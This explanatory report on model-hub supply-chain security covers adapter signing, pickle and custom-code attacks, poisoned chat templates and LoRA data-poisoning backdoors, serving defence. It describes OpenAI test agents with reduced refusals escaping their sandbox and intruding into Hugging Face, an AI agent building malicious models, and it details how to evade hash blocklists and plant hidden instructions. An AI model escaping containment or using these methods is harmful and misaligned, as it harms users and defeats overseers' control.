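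Signing protects much less against hijackers when it is automatic. If Kaggle signs whatever arrives through Ana's account, it also signs what a hijacker uploads. Users would also still have to notice when the signer's name is wrong, because the prototype would give a spoofed account a valid signature in its own name. OpenSSF's case study nonetheless says that signing saves users from having to guess whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account. If Ana instead signs through a separate Google login, a thief who has only her hub password can't produce her signature. The thief could still get one by breaking into the machine or workflow that does the signing, as hijackers of some Python packages have done.

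Signatures are most useful when an intruder has broken into the hub, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows why such a break-in is worth preparing for.

### The July 2026 intrusion

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces the intrusion to an OpenAI test of how well some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research prototype, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse for the test. The agents were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages and got out through it. OpenAI believes they were looking for the answers to the test. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Fortune reported that they took about 17,600 actions over the whole campaign, most of which failed.

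Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), two weeks after the attack. According to a summary by the Italian company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents gained permission to change source code in some of Hugging Face's own repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed change) to probe its automated build system. They also took a key that signed identity tokens and used it to make valid tokens. The key had no reported connection with model signing, but a hub that signs uploads on its users' behalf has to hold a signing key, and an intruder who took it could sign as any user.

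Hugging Face had firmer grounds for clearing its own software than for clearing public models. It compared its published packages and container images (ready-made bundles for running a program) with their expected hashes, and they matched. For public models, it relied on finding no evidence of tampering, so its conclusion was only as reliable as the records the intruders left behind.

Hugging Face's finding that no models were altered is very likely true, since the agents wanted benchmark answers and nobody has reported an altered model. But an attacker who wanted to plant backdoors might have used the same access to change what the hub delivered. Anyone who held a publisher's signature could have checked their own copy of an adapter in seconds, without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. Everyone else had to take the company's word for it or find an old copy to compare.

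### Recording what an adapter came from

A signature can cover provenance claims as well as a list of files. CoSAI describes these claims as having the form "model X came from process P with inputs I, according to A". Software publishers already make such claims under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for recording how software is built. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what an SLSA record contains: who or what ran the build, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of all inputs. SLSA and OMS both use in-toto statements and DSSE envelopes, so model publishers would not need new formats.

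For Ana's adapter, a useful record would include hashes of the base model, the training data, the training script and the finished folder, along with settings such as the rank and the learning rate. The base model's hash may be the most valuable entry, because the loading software could use it to refuse any other model, including one a stranger had uploaded under an abandoned name. A record for a probe or a sparse autoencoder would also need to name the layer the tool reads.

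Training data is harder to verify. In *Position*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) count poisoned and restricted data among the risks of open models. They propose that publishers use Sigstore both to sign their models and to prove properties of the datasets they used. If Ana records the hash of a private dataset, Bruno learns nothing about its contents, but she can't later give investigators a cleaned-up version, because its hash wouldn't match.

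The record also does not prove that Ana trained on that dataset, since she could hash a clean one and train on another. Software publishers reduce this risk by having an independent build service run the build and sign the record, so that falsifying the record requires breaking into the service. A company that rents out training could do the same for adapters. Ana would submit her data and script, and the company would train the adapter and sign a record of the inputs and the resulting adapter. The data could still contain poisoned examples, but a reviewer with access to it could at least search the text for them, which isn't possible with the matrices A and B.

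CoSAI also wants people to sign claims about properties, such as a benchmark score. These claims would be more convincing if signed by an independent tester than by the publisher. A signed result would apply to one exact set of files, so nobody could reuse one adapter's good score for another.

Most of this is still only planned. CoSAI's paper treats signed folders as the lowest of three maturity levels. When the paper appeared in September 2025, the OMS tool did not yet support provenance claims.

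### One adapter, endlessly many files

Doubling B and halving A changes an adapter's hash but not its behaviour, and this is only one of endlessly many such changes. Take any invertible r × r matrix M. Then

BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

because M and M⁻¹ cancel. A publisher could store BM and M⁻¹A instead of B and A, and the adapter would do the same thing.

At rank 1, M is a single nonzero number. If B is the column (2, 4) and A is the row (1.5, 2), their product has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). With M = 0.5, B becomes (1, 2) and A becomes (3, 4). Every stored number changes, but the product, which is the correction to the model, stays the same.

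Higher ranks allow far more variation. In a rank-16 adapter, someone could reorder the sixteen rules and flip the sign of any rule in both A and B without rounding any stored number. These changes alone give 16! × 2¹⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, versions for one corrected matrix. Small rounding errors in addition might change the last digits of the outputs, but no user would notice.

Blocklists based on hashes are easy to evade. If a hub bans a backdoored adapter by its hash, the attacker can double matrix B, halve matrix A and upload the adapter again within a minute, with a new hash and the same behavior. Programs have the same weakness, since different code can do the same thing, but an adapter is easier to disguise because the attacker needs only two multiplications and doesn't have to understand what is in it.

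A hub could convert every adapter to a standard form before hashing it. At rank 1 it could scale B to length 1 and adjust A to compensate, which turns both of the files above into B ≈ (0.447, 0.894) and A ≈ (6.71, 8.94). Singular value decomposition does a similar job at higher ranks. But two computers may round the last digit differently, which would give unrelated hashes. The hub would do better to store the banned adapter's product and measure how far each new upload's product is from it. This would catch disguised copies of a known adapter, but finding a new one that the attacker had trained to do the same thing would take a weight-based detector.

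### Merging, converting and quantising

People often run something other than what the publisher signed. Suppose Bruno merges Ana's adapter into its base model and uploads the result. Ana's signature covers the adapter matrices A and B, and the base model's signature, if it has one, covers the base weights W, so neither covers the merged weights W + (α/r)BA. Bruno can sign the merged file, but his signature shows only that the file came from him.

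Some servers combine the base model, adapters and prompt templates at runtime instead of saving a merged file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives this practice as one reason ordinary signing doesn't fit models well. Such a server can check each part's signature, but probably nobody has signed the combination.

Changing the file format breaks a signature too, even though the weights stay the same. This is fairly easy to fix by hashing each table of weights separately from its file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, converted one model from safetensors to GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. They reproduced the published file exactly when they used the publisher's version of the converter. A newer version wrote the same weights but different metadata, so hashes of the weights alone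 would still have matched.

Quantising causes more trouble because it changes the weights, storing them less precisely, often in about 4 bits each instead of 16, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. A third party usually does this. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could repeat the conversion from what the publisher had recorded. The original weights and calibration data were available for 148 of them, at least in principle, but none recorded the software environment used for the conversion, so none passed. This is partly because the test was strict, since GGUF has no standard field for the environment and a determined checker can guess it.

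Liu and Tsai took four repositories that disclosed more than most and tried to recreate their files in a common 4-bit format. Using only the information in the model cards, they reproduced none of them. The cards omitted the precision the publisher chose for each table of weights and the compiler setting that decides whether a computer rounds once or twice when it calculates a × b + c. When they supplied both, 7 of the 8 files they tried (four in the 4-bit format and four in an 8-bit one) matched exactly on x86 processors, and 5 of 8 matched on ARM.

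The calibration file records how much each weight matters on some sample text. An attempt to recreate it from the same text produced slightly different values for all 186 entries, and using the recreated file changed 141 of the model's 335 tables. A publisher therefore has to release the original calibration file for anyone to repeat the conversion.

When a checker can't require an exact match, it has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. Liu and Tsai estimate that in a model with 1.1 billion weights in the 4-bit format, about two million small, scattered changes could pass as legitimate variation. An attack may need far fewer. They made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly editing the numbers for a single word, and none of their statistical checks detected the edit.

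The proposed solution is a signed conversion record. Whoever quantises the model would sign a statement with hashes of the original weights and the calibration file, the precision chosen for each table, the software version and compiler settings, and the tokenizer and chat template. Independent checkers could repeat the conversion and publish whether they got the same file, so ordinary users would only have to look up the result. SLSA has places for all of this but doesn't require anyone to fill them in. The compiler setting that made results agree across machines had no measurable effect on quality in the one model tested, but as of September 2026 it was not the default in llama.cpp, the program most people use for conversion.

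A similar record for merging would identify the base model, the adapter, the scale and the software, so that anyone could redo the addition. In both cases the record would restore the link between the file people run and the files that the original publishers signed. It would not help if the originals were malicious. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after someone quantises them, and an accurately recorded conversion of such a model would pass every check.

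## Code and instructions that run when a file is loaded

A signature can show who published an adapter, but not what will happen when someone loads it. Some files in a repository can run code on the user's computer as they load. Others can add hidden instructions to the text that the model reads, which may do just as much harm if the model can browse the web or run programs. Security companies have decades of experience with malicious code, and much of that experience applies here. Hidden instructions are harder to recognise because they can consist of ordinary sentences.

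### Pickle files

Pickle stores a Python object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When a program loads a pickle file, Python carries out these instructions in order, which can include storing a number, finding a function by name, and calling it with given values. The format works this way because Python objects vary widely, and calling a function is the most general way to recreate one.

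When Python loads a harmless adapter in the old `.bin` format, which is a pickle file, it calls functions from PyTorch, the library most people use to run models, to turn stored bytes into the matrices A and B. But a pickle file can make Python call almost any function on the computer, including ones that start other programs. Bruno can't protect himself by inspecting the matrices first, because Python would make the harmful call while loading them.

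*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository, `cgruzicka/test-lora-weights`, whose two weight files had names typical of LoRA adapters. When Ali opened them in a controlled environment, they started a shell, surveyed the machine, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. The word "test" in its name suggests a trial run, so the case is weak evidence that attackers are targeting adapter users in particular.

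PyTorch now blocks most such attacks. Since version 2.6, its loading function has by default let a file call only the few functions needed to rebuild tables of numbers. Some programs turn this protection off to open old files, and it doesn't cover pickles opened by other libraries. That gap matters for interpretability tools because researchers often save probes with scikit-learn, a machine-learning library whose users commonly rely on pickle. A probe of 4,097 numbers could instead be saved in a format that can't start programs.

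### What safetensors removes

A safetensors file contains no instructions. It begins with the length of its header. The header lists each table's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The loader copies these numbers into memory and never calls a function named in the file.

The loader also checks that the tables fill the file exactly. For example, an adapter that corrects one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16 has two tables, A and B, which each take 131,072 bytes at two bytes a number. The header places A at positions 0 to 131,072 and B at 131,072 to 262,144. If anyone appends even one byte, the declared tables no longer account for all the data, and the loader stops with an error.

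GGUF, the single-file format popular on personal computers, also avoids pickle but has no such check. The file contains a header, general information (including the tokenizer and chat template), a list of tables, some padding and the weights, in that order. Programs such as llama.cpp use the positions in the list to find the weights and ignore any extra data. An attacker can therefore attach a Windows program after the last table without changing how the model loads or answers.

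Safetensors can't stop people from hiding data inside the weights. EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration, wrote malware into the least significant bits of a model's numbers, where it barely affected the output. Using two bits of each number, the adapter with 8,388,608 numbers from the earlier example could hold about 2.1 MB this way. But bytes hidden in weights, or attached to the end of a file, do nothing until another program extracts and runs them, and a defender is more likely to find that program than the hidden bits.

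### Custom Python code

Hugging Face's transformers library includes code for the common model designs. Someone who invents a new design can put its Python code in the model's repository and point to the right file with the `auto_map` entry in the configuration. The library runs this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The code then runs with all the user's permissions, before the library has read any weights.

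The fake Llama model that JFrog found on 24 November 2026 used this route, among others. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's post identifies the agent as ARTEX, a system for carrying out cyberattacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

The agent set up three ways for its program to run on the server. The configuration pointed to malicious Python code, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was designed to break out of the software that processes templates. Once running, the program collected passwords and access tokens from the server's settings and sent them out by adding a file to one of the attacker's Hugging Face repositories. Blocking traffic to unfamiliar sites would not have stopped this if Hugging Face was allowed.

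Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine, where the agent was testing it. It published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list, which is how JFrog learned so much about the operation. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model with no weights. It had no pickle file for a scanner to flag, and Hugging Face showed no warning. This version searched for a combination of folders and databases that looks like a particular model-serving platform, so the attacker may have had a specific target.

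Ordinary LoRA adapters don't need custom code, because PEFT already contains the code for applying them. Users should therefore be suspicious if they are told to enable custom code for an adapter on a mainstream Llama or Qwen model. PEFT may also download the base model named in the adapter's configuration. A user who enables custom code for the whole loading process could then run Python from the base model's repository, which they never chose, even if the adapter's repository contains only weights and a configuration.

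### When the safeguard fails

Refusing custom code protects users only if the library enforces the refusal. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, had several flaws that let a repository run code without permission. The security company Zafran found the flaws, and Mascellino (2026) explained in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that they all arose because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. An attacker only had to make the library check one thing and load another.

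- CVE-2026-44827 was a mistake with names. If the user hadn't requested a custom pipeline (the code that runs an image model's parts in order), the library turned Python's empty value, `None`, into text and looked for a file of that name. The safety check used different code and overlooked the file.
- CVE-2026-45804 exploited a delay. The library fetched the configuration twice, about 0.3 seconds apart, and checked only the first copy. An attacker who changed the configuration in between could get their code past the check.
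- CVE-2026-44513 covered three more variants. One of them skipped the check entirely when the user loaded a model from a local copy.

The delay is probably too short to exploit against any one user, but an attacker could catch some users of a popular repository. If the repository gets 10,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, an average of 0.035 users will be between the two requests at any moment. An attacker who briefly changed the configuration and then restored it would therefore catch about one user for every 29 attempts. Pinning an exact commit should prevent this attack, since both requests would then return the same configuration.

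Hugging Face released a corrected version, diffusers 0.38.0, on 1 May 2026, about six weeks after Zafran reported the first two flaws. The new version runs the check at the point where the library loads the code, which is a better design than adding a special case for each way around the check. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, and Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged it.

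These flaws mattered to people who use adapters for image models, mostly because they also load a base model. The attacks worked when a user loaded a complete pipeline, so loading a repository with only LoRA weights would probably not have triggered them.

### Tokenizer files and chat templates

A tokenizer's vocabulary pairs pieces of text with numbers. Suppose an adapter labels emails "spam" or "genuine", and each word is a single token. If someone swaps the two words' numbers in the vocabulary, the user sees "spam" whenever the model outputs the number for "genuine". The weights are authentic, and an explainer that reads the model's activations would show no error in how it classified the email. Users would soon notice that every label was reversed, but they might not notice a swap between two rare words.

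Chat templates give an attacker much more freedom. A template, usually written in the Jinja2 language, builds the text the model reads and can add standing instructions, known as a system message. Templates need conditions and loops to handle long conversations and to describe the tools a model can use. An attacker can use the same features to write a rule such as "if the user's last message contains this phrase, add this instruction", and the added instruction never appears in the chat window.

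An attacker can misuse a template to run code on the computer or to add instructions for the model. The fake Llama model's template tried to run Python code through the template software. The transformers library blocks this by processing templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no access to dangerous functions, and programs like llama.cpp don't use Python to process templates. Some servers process templates without a sandbox and remain vulnerable. A sandbox doesn't stop added instructions, because they use only permitted template features.

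### What an adapter repository can carry

| Route | Can it be in an adapter's repository? | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle weight file | Yes, as a `.bin` file | The user opens it without PyTorch's protection |
| Custom Python code | Yes, but ordinary adapter loading ignores it | The user permits custom code and loads a model or tokenizer that uses it |
| File that exploits a library flaw | Yes, but the known diffusers flaws needed a full pipeline | The user has a vulnerable version |
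| Altered vocabulary | Yes | The user takes the tokenizer from the adapter's repository |
| Poisoned chat template | Yes | The user takes the template from the adapter's repository |
| Program attached after the weights | Only in a format that tolerates extra bytes, such as GGUF | Something else extracts and runs it |

An adapter may work badly without the tokenizer and template from its own repository, because the publisher may have added new tokens or trained the adapter on conversations in a particular layout. If the publisher did neither, Bruno can use the base model's files instead.

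Interpretability tools are exposed to some of the same attacks. Many older sparse autoencoders are stored as pickle files, and an activation oracle may come with its own tokenizer and template. A poisoned template could also interfere with a probe made by someone else, because any text the template adds to the conversation changes the activations the probe reads.

### Poisoned templates in experiments

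The most thorough test of hidden instructions in templates is by Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. They used eighteen open models in GGUF format, from seven families and with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They left the weights alone and added fewer than ten lines to each template. If T is the original template and m is the conversation, the altered template T′ works like this:

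T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The hidden instruction π comes before everything else, including any system message from the company running the model. Without the trigger, the two templates produce identical text, so the model behaves the same way with either one.

In one experiment the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or altered template, and with or without the trigger. Accuracy averaged 89.6% with the original template and no trigger. With the altered template and the trigger, it fell to 14.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B answered only one of the 500 questions correctly. Either one alone changed accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

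The wrong answers were hard to spot. One model was asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally wanted him to become. Its normal answer was a priest, but with the trigger it gave an equally fluent answer, a medical doctor.

In another experiment, the hidden instruction was to include an attacker's web link. Models included it 90% of the time when the link was in plain view, 81% when it was in an invisible comment, and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it under the other conditions.

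Fogel and colleagues also ran three of the models on four inference engines (programs that run models): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is expected because the template is applied before the engine starts computing the model's answer.

When a model runs as an agent, a malicious template can cause harmful actions as well as misleading answers. The researchers gave a web-browsing agent an online shopping task, using a template with a hidden instruction that took effect when the checkout form appeared. In all four trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials that never reached a checkout, it sent nothing. On AgentDojo, a larger set of agent tests, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of triggered cases for Mistral-8B, 69% for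 GPT-OSS-20B and 19% for Qwen3-8B.

Qwen3-8B's low score is less reassuring than it looks. The model writes out its reasoning before acting, and often it ran out of space or the reasoning covered only the user's request. Whenever the attack worked, the reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction, so someone reading those logs could have noticed the attack.

Existing defences against prompt injection hardly helped. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads, and the defences try to keep the model from treating this outside material as commands. But a template's instruction arrives as part of the system message. On another set of tests, one defence cut the attack's success on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

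Fogel and colleagues also found that models which followed instructions better were easier to exploit. If the pattern holds, more capable models will be more vulnerable to this attack. They might also become more suspicious of strange instructions, but the experiments used models that are fairly small by current standards, so they don't establish which effect would be stronger.

### The Malspark scan

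Until recently, poisoned templates were known mainly from such demonstrations. On 26 November 2026, a security project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found attackers using poisoned templates. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious models with 2,428 downloads by the following day. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of repositories with GGUF files as 226,310, so about one in 45,000 of those was malicious. A later check found 2,807 downloads of the five models.

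Malspark's title exaggerates by calling downloads "victims", because nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. The count of five malicious repositories, on the other hand, may be too low. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), and Malspark's tool also looks for extra bytes in GGUF files, but neither check would find a backdoor in the weights. All five repositories held full models, not adapters.

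The first of the two accounts responsible, `Mir2k`, published two "uncensored" models, with 1,946 downloads between them. Each had a Windows program attached after the last table of weights. One copy of the program was followed by half a megabyte of filler, so that a scanner reading only the end of the file would miss the program, and the other was compressed to remove recognisable patterns. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

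Loading the model did not start the program. The attacker instead used the chat template to instruct the model to begin every answer with a line of code. If a user copied that line into PowerShell, Windows' command-line tool, it would extract the program from the model file and run it. Users of local models are used to copying commands from them, so some may well have done this.

`Mir2k` uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates and switched to a malicious template on the 26th. That template looked for the model in one fixed place, and about nine hours later the account replaced it with one that searched all the user's folders. Anyone who reviewed the template on the 25th would have found nothing wrong with it, although they could have found the extra bytes. People who pinned that day's version would still have had the hidden program on their disks, but not the template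 that prompted users to run it.

The attacker was also preparing for later attacks. ThreatRoundup reports that `Mir2k` had created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected to come out soon.

The second account, `timdedid`, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, aimed at people interested in computer security. The copies were downloaded 482 times in total. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it out of sight. The attack needed no further action from the user, but it worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

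Both were much cruder than the laboratory attacks. `Mir2k` had no trigger, so every answer began with the same odd line. The other attack's trigger, "What is", is so common that a tester would hit it within minutes. Fogel and colleagues used trigger phrases that only certain users would type. An attacker who used such a phrase would be harder to catch by testing the model, though a scanner reading the template could still find the rule.

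Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. On that date, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a copy of one `timdedid` model still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. The copy's hash matched the malicious file's.

### What hub scanners catch

Hugging Face checks uploads with antivirus software, a scanner for dangerous pickle files, and tools from Protect AI and JFrog. By May 2026, Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them (about 1.3%), according to The Next Web (2026). A suspicious file need not be malicious, since many honest publishers used pickle for years. If 500 of the flagged models were harmful, the other 99% would be harmless, and users might reasonably start to ignore the warnings.

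Scanners also miss some dangerous code. Hugging Face's pickle scanner, Picklescan, checks files for functions on a list of dangerous ones. ReversingLabs described in 2025 how researchers at another security company, Checkmarx, found functions that could run code but weren't on the list. Listing every dangerous function in Python is hard. PyTorch's own protection is sounder because it allows only the few functions that weights need.

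ReversingLabs found malicious models with broken pickle files that Picklescan couldn't handle properly. A broken pickle can still do harm because Python runs the instructions as it reads them and stops only when it reaches the broken part. heise online's *Hugging Face*, a news report about two such models, adds that the antivirus and Protect AI checks found no problem either.

Another gap is that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick. One of the `Mir2k` models had 9 billion weights, which would take 2.25 GB even at two bits each, so the file was almost certainly too big for the scan. Most adapters are far below the limit, so the scan covers them. It is also hard to hide an 11.47 MB program like `Mir2k`'s in a 16.8 MB adapter without someone noticing the size.

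Poisoned templates got past every scanner because none of them checked templates. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, and the scans raised no warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models, but neither committed to fixing it.

### Loading files in isolation

Bruno can limit the damage from malicious code, such as a credential stealer, by opening an unknown repository on a machine or in a container that holds no passwords and has no network access. A company whose servers need to download files from Hugging Face can allow downloads but block uploads to the site, which would have stopped the program JFrog found from sending out what it stole.

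Isolation works especially well for an old pickle adapter. Bruno can open it once in a sealed environment, save the matrices as safetensors and keep only the new file. The new file won't contain any code from the pickle, but it will still contain any backdoor in the matrices.

Malware analysts also routinely run a program in isolation to see whether it opens password files or contacts strange servers. `Mir2k`'s Windows program checked for signs of an isolated environment before continuing, as malware often does, but analysts have ways to counter such checks.

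A poisoned template has much less observable behavior than malicious code. It opens no files and makes no network connections, and its output is identical to the original template's until the trigger appears. The harm then comes through channels the user deliberately opened, such as the model's answers or an agent's permission to browse. Isolation still helps with agents, because an agent without access to real accounts can't expose them. But a wrong answer about a contract can pass through any sandbox, because the user asked for an answer.

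### Reading the template

Templates are easier for defenders to check because people can read them. Bruno already needs the base model to use an adapter, so he can usually get the official template from the model's original publisher and compare the two line by line, which will show any added rule. He should compare the templates themselves, not the text they produce for a few sample conversations, because that text will be the same if the samples don't contain the trigger.

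Many differences are legitimate. Companies add their own instructions, publishers fix mistakes, and some base models have no chat template, so an adapter that trains one to hold conversations has to include its own. Fogel and colleagues think that rejecting every difference would cause too many false alarms to be practical across a hub. The rule is reasonable for one person choosing one adapter, since that person can read the few lines that differ.

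A hub could instead look for the structure of an attack. Fogel and colleagues suggest flagging templates that loop through the messages, check the user's words for a particular phrase and then add a system instruction, especially if the instruction contains a web address or a demand for secrecy. This would have caught the poisoned templates they tested. An attacker could evade the check by encoding the trigger or spreading the rule over several parts of the template. But a legitimate template rarely needs to decode hidden text, so a hub could treat decoding as a reason to look more closely.

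Ordinary malware detection methods are not enough to judge what an instruction means. An antivirus program can recognise a known piece of code or an attempt to read saved passwords. But "Include this link as a helpful reference" might be an attack or a company directing customers to its own help page, depending on who added it and whether the user would have agreed. Rewording an instruction is also even easier than disguising code, so a list of known bad sentences would soon be useless.

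Reviewing every template may still be manageable, because people reuse templates so much. Fogel and colleagues found that Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks. The hub could then store the hashes of approved templates and review only new ones. Hashes work much better here than for adapter weights, because an attacker who changes a template's hash by adding a space only sends it back for review. Language models could do much of the reading, although an attacker might include text to mislead them.

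Without waiting for the hub, users of GGUF models can supply a template they trust instead of using the one in the file. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, can also rebuild a GGUF file without the extra bytes while leaving the weights unchanged. KIberblick sensibly advises people to read the tool's code before using it, since the tool is also a new download from someone they don't know.

If hubs begin to check templates, attackers can move the same rule into the weights. They can train an adapter to give wrong answers when a prompt includes "please answer precisely", and comparing templates will not reveal it.

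## Backdoors trained into a single adapter

An attacker can hide a rule in an adapter's weights by adding a few mislabelled examples to its training data. Suppose Bruno wants an adapter that screens messages to his chatbot for prompt injection, marking each one INJECTION or BENIGN. A dishonest publisher could train it on several hundred correctly labelled messages, plus a couple of dozen injections that all begin with the same odd phrase and are labelled BENIGN. The adapter would catch other injections as well as an honestly trained one does, but it would mark injections that begin with that phrase BENIGN.

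### How wrong labels become a hidden rule

During training, the software repeatedly adjusts A and B to bring the model's answers closer to the labels. The mislabelled messages differ from the other injections only in the phrase, so the easiest way to fit both groups is to make the answer depend on the phrase.

A LoRA adapter can represent this backdoor with a single rule. Suppose the classifier scores each message and answers INJECTION if the score is above zero. An ordinary injection might score 4. If training produces a rule that subtracts 7 when the phrase is present, the same injection with the phrase in front scores −3 and is labeled BENIGN. Without the phrase, the product of the rule's row in A and the input is close to zero, so the rule subtracts almost nothing and accuracy on ordinary messages stays the same. A real adapter would spread the effect over many rules and layers.

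File scanners cannot detect this kind of backdoor because the adapter contains no code or added text. It is the same size as a clean adapter and has the same tables, with the same names and shapes. Only the numbers in the tables differ. The mislabelled training examples would expose the attacker, but they never leave the publisher's computer.

### How many examples it takes

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained dozens of classifiers like this one to find out how many mislabelled examples an attacker needs. Most of them used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, with rank-16 adapters that adjusted seven matrices in each of its 28 layers. Each adapter contained about 18 million numbers.

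Lelle started with a public dataset of 546 labelled messages and added up to 50 poisoned ones. Each poisoned message was an injection labelled BENIGN, with the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front. (RFCs are numbered documents that mostly describe internet standards.) The test set had 116 other messages, 60 of them injections. The attack success rate is the share of those 60 that the adapter labelled BENIGN after Lelle put the trigger in front of them.

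| Poisoned examples | Attack success, 1.5B model | Attack success, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% (one run) | 0% |
| 5 | 0% (one run) | 25.6% |
| 10 | 1.7% (one run) | 85.0% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 100% (one run) |
| 25 | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |

The other figures are averages of three or four runs. On the smaller model, 10 poisoned examples had no effect. The adapter missed one message in 60 (1.7%), as did the adapter trained with no poisoned examples. With 25 poisoned examples, the adapter missed all 60. Its accuracy on ordinary messages was 95.7%, the same as the unpoisoned adapter's, so a user who ran the standard test would have seen no difference.

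With 18 to 22 poisoned examples, results varied a lot between runs. Lelle attributes this to which injections the program happened to pick for poisoning. That may be right, but each run also changed the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate the three possible causes. The 100% success rate is also uncertain, because it comes from a single run and 60 successes out of 60 are compatible with a true rate of about 95%.

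Lelle's summary describes 25 poisoned examples as 4.2% of the training set. With 546 clean examples, the correct figure is 4.4% (25 of 571), which doesn't affect the conclusion. The 4.2% seems to come from dividing 23, the number of poisoned examples at which average success first passed 90%, by the 546 clean ones.

The exact share of poisoned data hardly matters to a malicious publisher, who can poison as much as the attack needs because nobody else sees the training data. Honest publishers should be more worried that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough. If Ana trains a classifier on a downloaded dataset and a stranger has slipped 25 poisoned examples into it, she could publish a backdoored adapter without knowing. Her signature would still be valid, and a provenance record would correctly name the dataset.

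Lelle also investigated where in the model the backdoor acts. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on 30 injections with the trigger, while replacing the output of selected matrices with what a clean adapter produced at the same point. With no replacement, the attack worked on 22 of the 30. Lelle then replaced the output of the last matrix in the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Doing this in four neighbouring layers, a little past the middle of the model, reduced the number of successful attacks to one. Replacing the output of a matrix in the attention block, which moves information between tokens, never reduced it below 14.

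The test involved only one pair of adapters, but it is good evidence that this backdoor depended on a fairly small part of the model. Bruno couldn't use the method to check a download because it requires a clean adapter for comparison and messages that already contain the trigger.

### What sets the backdoor off

The adapter's backdoor responded almost entirely to the token "RFC". Lelle had expected the adapter to learn a sentence pattern, such as "a technical authority followed by a section number", and tested this by putting 42 different phrases in front of injections. With an adapter trained on 50 poisoned examples, references to other RFCs worked 96% of the time with section numbers and 90% without. References to other technical standards, such as ISO 27001, worked only 17% of the time, even when they had the same form. A section number on its own worked 5% of the time.

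The backdoor became this general only as it grew stronger. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFCs worked 26% of the time. With 25 examples, those rates rose to 100% and 92%.

Other models and triggers gave different results. Lelle trained adapters for the even smaller Llama 3.2 1B on the same poisoned data. In the two runs where the attack worked well, the adapter had learned to respond to "per" instead. Phrases that began with "per" worked 84–90% of the time, while other phrases worked 6–10% of the time. One of Lelle's nonsense control phrases, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", worked at least 85% of the time, apparently because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces, the first of which is "per".

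On the Qwen model, Lelle tried a trigger made mostly of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". With 25 poisoned examples, it worked 79% of the time on average. Replacing "authorized" with "approved" or changing the code at the end made little difference, but no unrelated phrase set off the backdoor. It seems to depend on several words together.

So the attacker can't fully control which part of the trigger matters, and a tester can't predict it either. A tester who tried ISO references on the Qwen adapter, assuming that official-looking citations are interchangeable, would usually have seen the injections caught. This limits one of Lelle's detectors, which tries likely phrases.

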